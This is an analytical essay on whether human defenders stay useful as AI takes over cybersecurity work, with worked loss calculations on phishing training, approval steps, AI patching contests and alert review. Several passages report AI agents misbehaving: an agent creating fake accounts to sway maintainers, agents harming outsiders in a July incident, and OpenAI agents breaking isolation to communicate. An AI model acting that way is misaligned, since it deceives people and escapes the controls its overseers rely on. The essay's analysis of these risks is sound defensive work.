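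Training protects an organisation less than it protects each individual member. In an office of 20 people who respond independently, cutting each person's response rate from 13.4% to 7.5% lowers the chance that at least one of them responds from 94% to 79%. An attacker who needs only one account, no matter whose, will probably still get it. Training is more useful for protecting a particular person, such as the only employee who can release large payments. Personalised AI messages are also most dangerous to such a person, because a generic message to the whole office would probably have fooled someone anyway.

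### Procedures that work after the lie succeeds

The main reply to the argument about deception is that some lies will succeed, but their effects can be limited. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind part of the 7,700-person trial, advises organisations to assume that phishing will eventually compromise some accounts and to limit the damage. After the July incident, AISI (2026) similarly concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Three common procedures apply the same principle to people.

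A hardware key is a small device that proves its owner's identity at login by signing a request from the website. The signature is valid only for the web address where the owner registered the key. A fake login page has a different address, so it can't get a usable signature, even if the owner believes the page is real.

A call-back protects against a faked voice. An employee who gets an urgent request by phone hangs up and calls the supposed caller on a number already on file. The attacker may have copied the voice perfectly but doesn't control that number.

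Two-person approval means that a payment or a change to important code needs a second person's consent, so an attacker has to deceive both. If p is the chance that the first person approves a fraudulent request and s is the chance that the second approves it once the first has,

chance that both approve = p × s.

Suppose two approvers would each approve one fraudulent request in ten when judging alone. If they judge independently, one fraud in 100 gets through. If the second trusts the first enough to approve 80% of the frauds the first approved, eight in 100 get through, so the second approver stops only two of the ten that the first missed. The Mythos 5 agent's fake accounts exploited the same tendency, because a maintainer who sees several people endorse a change may check it less carefully. Ignoring endorsements from unknown accounts would remove that influence without requiring maintainers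 to identify the fake ones.

Simple barriers can stop AI agents too. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Mythos 5 gave up on an attack in AISI's simulations, it usually did so because of a practical obstacle rather than the harm it might do. In one run it could not open a GitHub account because of a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out automated users. But the agent in the real incident created several accounts, so such barriers may not stop every attempt.

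Attackers will look for ways round all of these procedures. Someone who loses a hardware key needs another way to log in, and a criminal can ring the help desk and pretend to be that person. A key also doesn't protect employees who run a malicious file, which is how the Binance thieves got into a colleague's computer. Opening unfamiliar code on an isolated system, as the suspicious member of the public did in July, would protect them better. A call-back fails if the real colleague doesn't answer, and a skilled liar will choose a time when that colleague is on a flight. Call-backs work only if employees are required to wait for an answer, and if managers don't punish an employee who made an important customer wait unnecessarily.

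### Whether the procedures leave people a role

Some of these procedures do remove the need for human skill. Where every login requires a hardware key, an employee who is excellent at recognising fake login pages prevents almost no more loss than one who is very bad at it. People are then security-obsolete at that task because of the hardware key rather than AI.

Replacing people with AI would not end the problem, because AI agents also fall for lies. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes a test of 11 models on tasks that included handling money. In the Chinese version of the test, deception succeeded in 16.9% of cases against GPT-6, the most resistant model, and in 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the English version, success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. The agents rarely checked a request even when they had the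 tools to do so, and attacks succeeded much more often when they had no way to check. The test had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

A person and an AI system may still make a good pair if different lies fool them. Instructions hidden in a file can take over an AI coding assistant but have no effect on a maintainer who reads them. A maintainer may give in to social pressure that wouldn't affect a program that only tests the code. If the two fail on different attacks, s in the formula stays low. That advantage disappears if the person accepts the AI's advice without checking it.

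A second approver often costs little compared with the loss they could prevent. In a hypothetical example, a company makes 1,000 large payments a year, and a second person spends five minutes checking each one. At £40 an hour, this costs about £3,300 a year. If the check lowers the yearly chance of a £1 million fraud from 1% to 0.5%, it saves £5,000 a year on average, which is more than it costs. If AI checks improve until the yearly chance of fraud is only 0.2% without the second person, that person can save at most £2,000 a year on average, which is less than the check costs.

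The call-back preserves a role for people that doesn't depend on detecting lies. The finance director who answers the phone only has to say whether they asked for the payment. An AI system could make the call and compare the answer with the request, but it can't supply the answer, because the decision to pay was the director's. This holds only while people make such decisions. If a company lets AI agents order and pay for supplies, the call may reach another agent, which an attacker may already have deceived.

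## AI systems as defenders and secure design

People could become useless as defenders and still keep the things they wanted to defend. Patients, for example, need their hospital records to stay private and available, whether people or machines protect those records. If AI defends at least as well as it attacks, systems could stay secure without human defenders.

### Twenty-three contests between AI teams

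*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) compared AI attackers and defenders in 23 contests on the training platform Hack The Box. In each contest, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws and had 15 minutes to protect their own machine and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both running Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full control of its machine from the start, while the attacker knew only its target's internet address. The two lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested, and the paper urges defenders to adopt it.

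| What the agent had to do | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker: get into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender: repair at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender: repair a flaw and keep all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender: do both and keep the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

By the most lenient measure, defenders succeeded 54.3% of the time and attackers 28.3%. If the true rates were equal, a gap this wide would appear only about 2% of the time. But 14 of the 25 defenders that repaired a flaw did not keep their services fully available. They often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. In a hospital, a defender could fix a flaw in the X-ray viewer but leave doctors unable to open images.

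Under the two stricter measures, the difference between attack and defence was no longer statistically significant. Balassone and colleagues describe this as near-parity, but 46 results are too few to show that. When defenders had to keep services running, attackers led by 4.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 13.6-point lead for defence to a 22.3-point lead for attack. When defenders also had to keep attackers out, attackers led by 13 points, with an interval from a 3.6-point lead for defence to a 29.7-point lead for attack. The results are compatible with a large advantage for attackers. An experiment would need about 155 results on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 13 points.

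Even equal rates would not mean half the machines were safe. Attackers failed to enter 33 of the 46 machines, but only seven defenders met the strictest standard. Some attackers ran out of time or never found a flaw. Twelve contests ended in draws, and captured flags decided only three of the other 11. People also had to step in when agents lost focus or could not get a tool to work, so the experiment does not show what the agents would have done alone.

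### What the AI Cyber Challenge produced

DARPA's 2025 contest gave AI defenders more time and no opponents. Seven systems spent about 143 hours searching real open-source programs for planted flaws and writing patches, without human help. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reported that they found 77% of 70 planted flaws and patched 61%. The organisers later found that only 63 flaws had been planted, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives corrected figures of 54 found (86%) and 43 patched (68%). The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws that had not been planted.

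These totals combine all seven systems, several of which broke down. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that the systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the competition. Another produced more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw before it ran out of computing resources and crashed. The winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, built most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped. The rules barred the teams from touching their systems, but in ordinary use a technician could restart a crashed defender and prevent large losses at very little cost.

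Patches were less reliable than the totals suggest. About 84% of Atlantis's patches were correct, but the lowest rate that Zhang and colleagues discuss for any system was 23%. They also had two simpler AI agents try to fix the flaws, and asked experts to examine the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but made it draw the wrong colours along edges, and a similar mistake in a program for viewing X-rays could mislead a doctor.

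Those two agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, but the problem persists. The open-source security foundation OpenSSF reports a review of 630 AI patches in which 20–40% were wrong despite passing all automated validation, and concludes that only manual review can catch such errors. *PatchBench* (September 2026) gives some reason to doubt that conclusion. The benchmark adds automatic checks that a patched program still behaves properly on harmless inputs, and the average pass rate was 63.4%. Without the check on the program's output, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored 9.4 percentage points higher. Better tests can therefore catch some of these errors without manual review, though somebody still has to decide which behaviour the tests should protect.

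*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven systems from the contest were largely unusable outside their original teams more than half a year later. Each depended on cloud infrastructure that the organisers had shut down, and Atlantis alone needed more than 20 virtual machines. The researchers built a framework that runs such systems on local computers, moved Atlantis to it and found ten new bugs in eight projects.

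Results have improved since then. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that one finalist, FuzzingBrain, later found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and that maintainers had patched 36 of them. That is a much higher share than maintainers patched of the flaws Anthropic reported, though Anthropic reported far more. Team Atlanta found 25 flaws in 16 projects, and maintainers had fixed nine.

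People still check these systems' findings before maintainers receive them. After the contest, outside engineers reproduced 27 suspected flaws before reporting any. Some turned out not to be security problems. The documentation for Apache POI, a document library, warns users to expect errors of any type when the library processes a file, so the project doesn't count an input that merely triggers an error as a flaw. Woeste suggests that the systems should read such documentation themselves, which would automate part of the engineers' job.

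Operators of critical infrastructure have been harder to persuade to use these tools. Theori, which came third, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some could not get permission to use the tools, while others thought their human teams were good enough. Trail of Bits, which came second, has had more success with medical devices, working with the US health department. Slow adoption keeps human defenders employed, but it doesn't show that they outperform the AI systems.

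### Continuous automatic repair

*Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security in April 2026, describes a possible "self-healing network" in which AI agents would continually scan all the software an organisation uses and patch flaws as they find them. The agents would share what they learn, so a discovery in one place would protect everyone with the same program. Customers would need new rights for this to work, because software vendors now control when patches appear. Customers and vendors would also have to settle who is liable if a customer's agent changes a vendor's program and the program then fails.

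The proposal depends on patches that organisations can trust without a long delay. If 84% of an agent's patches are correct, as with Atlantis, and its errors are independent, the chance that ten patches are all correct is about 17% (0.84¹⁰). Many bad patches would do little harm, but a hospital cannot know in advance which ones. The essay suggests that AI could test each patch on a copy of the customer's system. This would catch a conflict with a scanner if the copy included the scanner, so the hospital would need an accurate record of its equipment and how staff use it.

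Old equipment is a bigger obstacle. Many security cameras, cars and industrial controllers run software that no team maintains, and some cannot be patched at all. For these, the essay proposes AI that inspects incoming data and blocks attacks before they reach the device. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) offers early evidence that AI can protect vulnerable devices. An AI defender contained attacks that fully compromised a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower when they were undefended. However, Alias Robotics was again testing its own technology, and results from two robots do not show that the approach would work in an oil refinery.

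An AI filter also gives attackers something new to deceive. The Schneier on Security essay expresses doubt that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, and an AI defender is an obvious target because it constantly reads hostile data. Regulation delays even good patches. One reader of the essay pointed out that makers of safety-critical products must complete a lengthy process before releasing any fix, and expected those rules to take years to change.

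### Training agents to attack

Automatic repair starts with finding the flaws an attacker would use. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that defenders should therefore train AI to attack. Developers try to prevent misuse by filtering training data and teaching models to refuse, but attackers can remove these safeguards from a model they run themselves. The paper concludes that because attackers will have capable agents anyway, defenders need equally capable ones to predict attacks.

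Models would train in cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real networks, and learn from whether each exploit worked. Under the paper's proposal, developers would also test how dangerous each version of a model is and restrict its use accordingly. The attacking agents would stay in the range, but their records would help produce patches and tests, and train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws. Defenders could then release those defensive agents widely.

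The history of the PHP flaws supports part of this argument. PHP's developers knew about the memory-limit problem for two years, but agreed on a repair only after researchers using AI had built a working attack. The founder of PentesterLab, a security training company, argues instead that defenders don't have to prove a weakness is exploitable, because they can strengthen any code that looks fragile (PentesterLab, 2026). That is good advice when the change is small and the defender owns the code. The PHP repair was neither small nor confined to the developers' own code, so they had good reason to want proof first.

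Keeping the attackers contained is the proposal's weak point. The paper recommends logging every action and strict isolation. AISI's agents lacked that isolation when they acted against outsiders in July 2026, so that incident supports the paper's advice. The break-in at Hugging Face is a more serious objection, because OpenAI had intended to isolate its agents from one another and they found a way to communicate. A better-trained attacker can also do more damage if isolation fails.

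It may also be impossible to make an agent purely defensive, because an agent that finds a flaw and explains its cause has already done much of an attacker's work. Restricting the agent to repair still helps, since reliable exploits can be difficult to write, but it helps less as other models get better at writing them.

The paper considered that criminals might find AI agents too unreliable to use, but the ARTEX campaigns have since ruled that out. It is still unclear how much a specially trained attacker helps defenders who can already use general models to find more flaws than they can repair.

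### Cheap labour for strict rules

Many attacks succeed because an employee's account can do far more than the job requires. Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* argues that organisations know how to prevent this, but the necessary rules take too much human work. AI could do that work cheaply.

One use of that labour is monitoring. An AI system would read every command an employee enters, block the most suspicious ones and flag others for review. In a hypothetical company, 1,000 employees each take 200 recorded actions a day, or 200,000 in total. If the system wrongly flags one in 1,000, reviewers receive 200 false alarms a day, which take almost 17 hours to check at five minutes each. The essay therefore also proposes that AI investigate the suspicious events, which could leave people with only the cases it cannot explain.

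AI could also write much narrower permissions for software. SELinux, a set of security tools for the Linux operating system, lets an administrator specify exactly what each program may do. Several versions of Linux come with it switched on and with general rules in place, but writing detailed rules for a particular program is tedious. A person might have to write 100 lines of rules for one small program, run it, work out which permission is missing and try again. An AI agent could do this quickly. Ordinary software then enforces the rules, so an attacker cannot get an exception by manipulating an AI model. However, the agent might allow too much in order to get the program working. A second check could look for permissions the program never uses.

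The essay's most radical suggestion is to take powerful commands away from employees. Employees would describe what they need in plain English, and an AI administrator would carry it out. This would make it harder for a dishonest employee to hide a harmful step in a complicated command, but it would concentrate power in the AI system. The Binance thieves misused the company's internal AI tool to take over two developers' computers, which shows how an assistant with broad access can help an intruder.

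The essay is "very unsure" whether these measures would greatly reduce risk overall. One reason for optimism is that an employee who might succeed on the hundredth attempt can be fired after the first. An outsider using a stolen password risks losing only that password and can return with another. Strict permissions are more useful against such an outsider because they limit the damage from every stolen account, including any that nobody has noticed.

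### Designing flaws out

Software built with fewer flaws needs less monitoring and repair. The invented X-ray viewer was vulnerable because it set aside memory for an image without checking that the image would fit. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java normally stop a program from writing past the end of the memory it has set aside. A malicious file may still crash the viewer, but it cannot overwrite neighbouring memory and take control.

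This protection applies only to code written in the safe language. People who write websites in PHP rarely have to think about memory, but PHP itself is mostly written in C, which lacks these checks, and the PHP2Shell flaws were in that C code. Decades of essential software are in C and similar languages. AI could help translate it, but each translation has to preserve the old program's behavior, the same difficulty that makes patches unreliable.

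Formal verification goes further by proving that a program has a stated property for every possible input. Let n be the number of bytes in an image file and m the number of bytes of memory set aside. A repaired viewer follows this rule:

if n > m, reject the file; otherwise, copy n bytes.

The proof must show that the viewer never copies more than m bytes. If n is greater than m, it copies nothing. Otherwise, it copies n bytes, which fit. The property therefore holds for every file. Testing could never establish this by trying every possible n and m, because if both are 32-bit numbers there are 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion.

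The proof covers only the specification, which is the property somebody wrote down. That property would still hold if the viewer showed a doctor the wrong patient's X-ray. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described, so it doesn't cover a faulty chip or a device that can write directly to the computer's memory. Nor does it prevent a clerk from giving a password to a convincing caller.

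Formal verification is rare because it is expensive. The best-known verified operating system kernel, seL4, has roughly 10,000 lines of code, while Linux has tens of millions. AI suits this work unusually well because a small program called a proof checker tests every step. If an AI system writes a bad proof, the checker rejects it, so nobody has to trust the AI or follow its reasoning. People only have to read the specification and decide whether it expresses what they want. This answers the worry that people will be unable to check what AI defenders do, at least for properties that can be stated briefly. A full specification of a hospital's records system, however, might be as hard to read as the program itself.

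### Which side AI favours

Attackers might keep the advantage even if software becomes much better. Balassone and colleagues summarise the usual argument that attackers need only one working exploit and lose little by failing and trying again, while defenders must stop every exploit and test and install each repair without disrupting anyone. The 23 contests could not measure the difficulty of installing repairs because each defender controlled a single machine and could change it at once.

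PentesterLab replies that modern attacks, like those on browsers, need a chain of flaws, and that breaking any link stops the attack. Suppose there are r separate routes into a company, each requiring k flaws, and an attacker has a probability a of finding each flaw. If these chances are independent,

chance of a break-in = 1 − (1 − aᵏ)ʳ.

If a system has 50 routes in and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each flaw, the attacker is almost certain to get in when each route requires only one flaw. If every route requires three, the chance falls to about 5%. This arithmetic supports PentesterLab's argument, but the result is sensitive to better AI. With three flaws still required, doubling the attacker's chance of finding each flaw to 20% raises the chance of a break-in to about 33%. If defenders instead repair enough code to cut the chance of finding each flaw from 10% to 5%, the chance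 of a break-in falls below 1%.

Many real attacks need no long chain, as the flaw in Ghost showed, and a deceived employee may let an attacker in without any software flaw. PentesterLab also argues that defenders have better AI, because companies that sell exploits work in secret and cannot send their targets' code to an outside model. Its founder expected this to leave those companies months behind. But the attacker who robbed the South Korean banks relied mainly on a DeepSeek model, so a weaker model can be enough against a poorly protected target.

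Attackers have the clearest advantage in deployment. Mayoral-Vilches cites an analysis of 3,549 flaws paired with exploits, in which the median time between disclosure and exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. Most of the fall came before capable AI agents existed, since the median was already 68 days in 2021. The figures also exclude the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploited. Still, 54% of the exploits now appear by the day of disclosure, so even a customer who installs every patch immediately would be too late to stop some of them. Memory-safe code and narrow permissions help in those cases because they work before anyone knows about the flaw.

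The balance between attack and defence will probably differ between organisations for a long time. A company that owns its code, updates it daily and can replace old machines is well placed to use AI for defence. A water company with controllers from the 1990s faces better attackers but can use few of the remedies. Its losses could grow even as the average company becomes safer.

### Obsolete labour and lost security

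The test for obsolescence measures how much a person reduces losses, not how large the losses are. For example, two hospitals might each pay an analyst £80,000 a year. At the first, AI alone would leave an expected loss of £50,000, so no analyst could save enough to justify the salary. At the second, AI alone would leave an expected loss of £5 million, which the analyst would reduce by only £50,000. Both analysts are security-obsolete at this task, but only the first hospital's patients are well protected. The second hospital should probably spend the salary on replacing old equipment.

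Good design can make people obsolete by removing the danger they used to watch for. When a programming language makes memory checks itself, a programmer who was expert at spotting missing ones has less to do, and users are safer. This is very different from people adding nothing because attacks have become too fast or too subtle for them, while the AI defenders are failing too.

A hospital that replaces its analysts with an AI defender depends on that system to keep working. In a hypothetical case, the system fails for a week once every 20 years. The failure costs £10 million if nobody knows how to protect the hospital without the AI, and £4 million if trained staff can take over. Those staff save an average of £300,000 a year, although in 19 years out of 20 they would appear to do nothing. The hospital would have to pay for them to practise regularly without the AI, even in years when it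 worked.

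## Human approval in security operations

A hospital that keeps trained staff in case its AI defender fails must also decide what those staff do while the AI is working. They could review its alerts and approve or reject any action that might disrupt the hospital. Whether this reduces losses depends on how often the staff are right, how much they rely on the AI's recommendations, and how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

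### The path of an alert

A detection rule raises an alert when it matches something suspicious, such as a laptop contacting an unfamiliar address. In tier-1 triage, the first stage of review, an analyst either closes the alert or passes it to a more experienced colleague, who can investigate further and disconnect a machine or disable an account. Most alerts have an innocent explanation, so analysts close most of them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) warns that closing an alert about a real threat is dangerous because nobody may look at it again.

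Analysts spend most of their time on an alert collecting information. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork at a large university, where two researchers worked as analysts. For a typical alert, an analyst looks up the outside address's reputation, searches the logs for the internal computer that contacted it, identifies that device and finds its owner. An AI agent can do all of these lookups, but it remains an open question how much more it may do without human approval.

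Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, sorted security agents from the research literature into four levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the system does | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only makes recommendations | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | Assists a human operator | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | Does parts of the job alone but needs approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
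| 3 | Does the whole job with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |

The survey found an approval step in 85.7% of defensive systems and 17.0% of offensive ones, counting every system below Level 3 as having one. Most of these are research systems, so the figures are weak evidence of what companies have installed. The figures also measure the authority that designers gave each system, which can differ from its ability. Defenders keep the approval step largely because a mistaken response can disrupt their own services.

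### A worked example with 10,000 alerts

In a hypothetical example, an organisation receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real attacks, and a person needs five minutes to review each alert. Reviewing all 10,000 would take about 833 hours a day, or more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts.

An AI filter catches 99% of the real attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other alerts. It therefore flags about 110 alerts a day, which people can review in about nine hours. Suppose the reviewers recognise every false alarm but dismiss 10% of the real attacks.

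| Daily result (invented figures) | People review everything | AI filter acts alone | People review what the filter flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of review | 833 | 0 | 9 |
| Real attacks caught, out of 10 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| False alarms acted on | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Adding reviewers to the filter lowers detection from 99% to about 89% and removes about 100 false alarms. Let M be the average cost of missing a real attack and F the cost of acting on a false alarm. The review is worth its cost when

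99.9 × F > 0.99 × M + reviewers' pay.

Leaving pay aside, review is therefore worthwhile only if a missed attack costs less than about 101 times as much as a false alarm. Suppose a missed attack costs £10,000 on average, since other defences stop many of them, and reviewers earn £40 an hour. Missed attacks and pay then cost about £10,300 a day. If the automatic response cuts off a working computer at a cost of £500, review prevents about £50,000 of needless disruption and is well worthwhile. If the response only makes an employee log in again, at a cost of £2, review prevents just £200 of disruption, so the filter should act without it.

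Redmond Magazine's *Using LLMs in SecOps Without Handing AI the Keys* (2026) repeats the common rule that a person should stay in the loop for anything irreversible. This is a reasonable approximation, because irreversible actions often do serious harm when they are mistakes. But reversible actions can also do serious harm, such as shutting down a hospital's servers for an hour, and some irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting one junk email, do very little.

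The filter also clears about 9,890 alerts a day, including one real attack every ten days. Finding that attack would take a reviewer more than 8,000 hours and cost about £330,000. If missing it costs £10,000, people are security-obsolete at reviewing cleared alerts, though they are useful for approving shutdowns.

The simulation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* has a similar trade-off. When analysts review all flagged alerts instead of 12% of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. Assuming, as the paper does, that 2% of events are attacks, the extra review is worthwhile if a missed attack costs less than about 68 times as much as a false alarm, before counting the analysts' pay. In the paper's equations, every additional review lowers detection and the only benefit is fewer false alarms, so the paper's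 preference for partial review cannot rest on detection.

### Measured accuracy

The assumption that people dismiss 10% of real attacks is realistic. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) used operational data to estimate that experienced analysts recognise 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. On 794 simulated cases, an agent from their employer, Amazon Web Services, recognised 97.1% of real attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. The comparison is loose because the analysts did not work on the same cases, but it suggests that AI has overtaken analysts at recognising attacks and is no better than them at ruling out harmless activity.

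How many attacks an agent misses depends heavily on its design. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity, including an attack, and gave 1,247 alerts to agents that could search the logs. Five common designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The agents often closed an alert because a search had found nothing, even though they might have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to check its own work made the results worse. In one design, the check corrected 16 mistakes but introduced 79 new ones.

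Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without sharing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides between them. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. A separate AI reviewer can therefore do some of the checking that people usually do. But the test was easier than it looks, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Anyone who knew this could have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts by flagging everything from those two rules.

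### When a person makes the AI worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

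People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified 81% of birds correctly, AI 73% and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, an approval step that helps today may start to do harm once the AI improves.

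Newer AI has not changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) analyzed 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task, although this may reflect other differences between the experiments. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of AI alone. Both analyses cover many kinds of work, so an experiment with security analysts is more relevant here.

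In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), Bono, a Microsoft employee, tested one of the company's agents with 167 professional analysts. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked unaided, while another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. The agent had made no mistakes on the original 93 emails, so Bono replaced some of its verdicts with false ones to see whether analysts would notice.

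| What the agent did | Analysts' mistake | Unaided | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged an attack | Dismissed it | 18% | 12% |
| Wrongly cleared an attack | Cleared it too | 17% | 46% |
| Correctly cleared a harmless email | Called it an attack | 35% | 14% |
| Wrongly flagged a harmless email | Called it an attack too | 48% | 54% |

When the agent wrongly cleared an attack, analysts who saw its verdict were almost three times as likely to miss it. They were not significantly more likely to accept its false alarms. Bono concludes that analysts should stop reviewing emails the agent has cleared. Microsoft's product already closes these emails automatically. Hiding them accounted for most of the 6.5-fold increase in attacks found per minute of analysts' time.

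The experiment also weakens the case for reviewing flagged emails. The agent found every attack in the original emails, but analysts dismissed 12% of them, which lowered detection to 88%. That set had only 11 attacks, and no agent will stay perfect for long. But even with an imperfect agent, analysts rejected only 46% of its false alarms. At these rates, review in the worked example would remove about 46 false alarms a day and lose 1.2 real attacks. It would be worthwhile only if a missed attack were less than about 39 times as harmful as a false alarm, compared with 101 times before. This threshold is rough because Bono altered only five emails to create the false alarms.

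### Over-reliance

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Analysts in Bono's experiment mostly made errors of omission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when the correction took extra work. Tired analysts with long queues have a similar reason to leave mistakes uncorrected.

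Much of the research on automation bias may exaggerate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias, but five of them used online workers doing unfamiliar tasks in which they had no stake. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker bias or none. But Bono's analysts were professionals doing a familiar kind of task and earned more for accurate answers, so expertise and incentives do not remove the problem.

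Banstola and colleagues observed more scepticism in daily work. They built an AI assistant for the university's analysts and studied 108 alerts on which six analysts chose to use it. The analysts kept at least some of the assistant's text in 91% of their reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. They used it much more after it began attaching screenshots from the original sources, which let them check a claim without repeating the search. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the assistant had invented it.

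Disagreeing with AI is useful only if the person is right, and Banstola and colleagues could not check this because they had no independent record of which alerts were real attacks. When the analysts disagreed with the AI, they mostly changed uncertain or malicious verdicts to harmless ones, perhaps because they knew the network better or because they missed something. By the end of the study, one analyst reported never working without the assistant. Such dependence could make analysts less sceptical over time.

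### The CrowdStrike outage

A defender can do as much damage as an attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its own software, which customers' machines installed automatically, and millions of Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand. An AI defender that could change every machine at once might cause a similar failure, though no AI agent caused this one.

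Trying the update on a small group of machines first would have been a better test than asking a person to approve it. The fault became obvious only when computers ran the update, so somebody who only read a description of it would probably have approved it. Suppose an update goes to a million computers and a crash costs £500 per machine. A faulty update costs £500 million if every machine installs it at once, but £5 million if 1% install it an hour early and the release is halted before the rest do. If one update in 10,000 is faulty, the trial hour saves an average of £49,500 per update. The trial is worthwhile unless an hour without the update exposes customers to greater losses, as it might during a fast-moving attack. Software can run the trial and halt the release, so the outage is better evidence for gradual releases than for human approval.

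People are more clearly useful after something has failed. Eugene Spafford's *Single Point of Everything; 4 Important Questions* (2026) describes a Microsoft 365 outage that began on 12 November 2026 and was still under way a day later. It disabled Microsoft's AI assistant and part of the software that security teams use to watch for intruders. Microsoft reversed a configuration change whose timing matched the outage, but had not confirmed that it was the cause. An Australian fruit grower confirmed workers' flights by hand, which took three or four hours instead of one. Spafford advises organisations to name the person who will improvise when their AI agents and suppliers are both offline. Like the hospital's standby staff, that person doesn't have to approve alerts during the rest of the year.

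### Knowledge of the organisation

Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, has also argued that experienced staff know things about their organisation that AI does not. *New Myths for Old* (2026), published in April on the blog of CERIAS, Purdue's security research centre, gives the example of a senior engineer who knows which systems can tolerate a certain failure. In July, CERIAS's *Invoice Enclosed* (2026) added evidence from companies that regretted cutting jobs. Ford, for instance, brought in about 350 veteran engineers after its automated quality systems missed flaws. It also kept the AI, and then ranked first among mainstream brands in a new-car quality survey for the first time in 16 years.

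The university analysts' AI assistant was unsure about 15 alerts in which a computer had opened a "tunnel", a connection that can let outsiders reach it. The analysts closed all 15 as harmless because students there often set up tunnels for their own projects. This fact was not in any database the assistant could search.

That example also suggests the best reply to Spafford, which is that somebody could write "students here often run tunnels" in the assistant's instructions, and the analysts would lose most of their advantage on those alerts. In October 2025, Schneier on Security's *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance* endorsed Miessler's prediction that AI would take three to five years to absorb the context of a whole company. Some knowledge is harder to record. The blog rud.is gives the example of a finance team that ignores security warnings at the end of each quarter, and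 such habits change without anyone updating a document. Analysts may therefore keep their advantage longest on recent, local facts they can learn by phone.

Ford's experience is weaker evidence about security. The company did better with veteran engineers than it had without them, but other changes may have contributed. Unlike attackers, car defects also do not adapt to avoid detection.

### Priorities and legal responsibility

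The essay *Cheap Competence, Hostile Frontier* accepts that AI may take over every technical task in security, and it questions lists of skills that only people have, because the field keeps revising them as AI improves. It argues that people will keep some roles for other reasons. One such role is deciding what to protect and how much risk to accept. Setting the values of M and F in the worked example partly involves decisions of this kind.

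This role may need very few people. A hospital's board could set its priorities a few times a year and leave the AI to apply them to 10,000 alerts a day. The board will not foresee every conflict, so the AI should pass unforeseen ones to someone with authority over the hospital's priorities. Tier-1 analysts usually do not have that authority.

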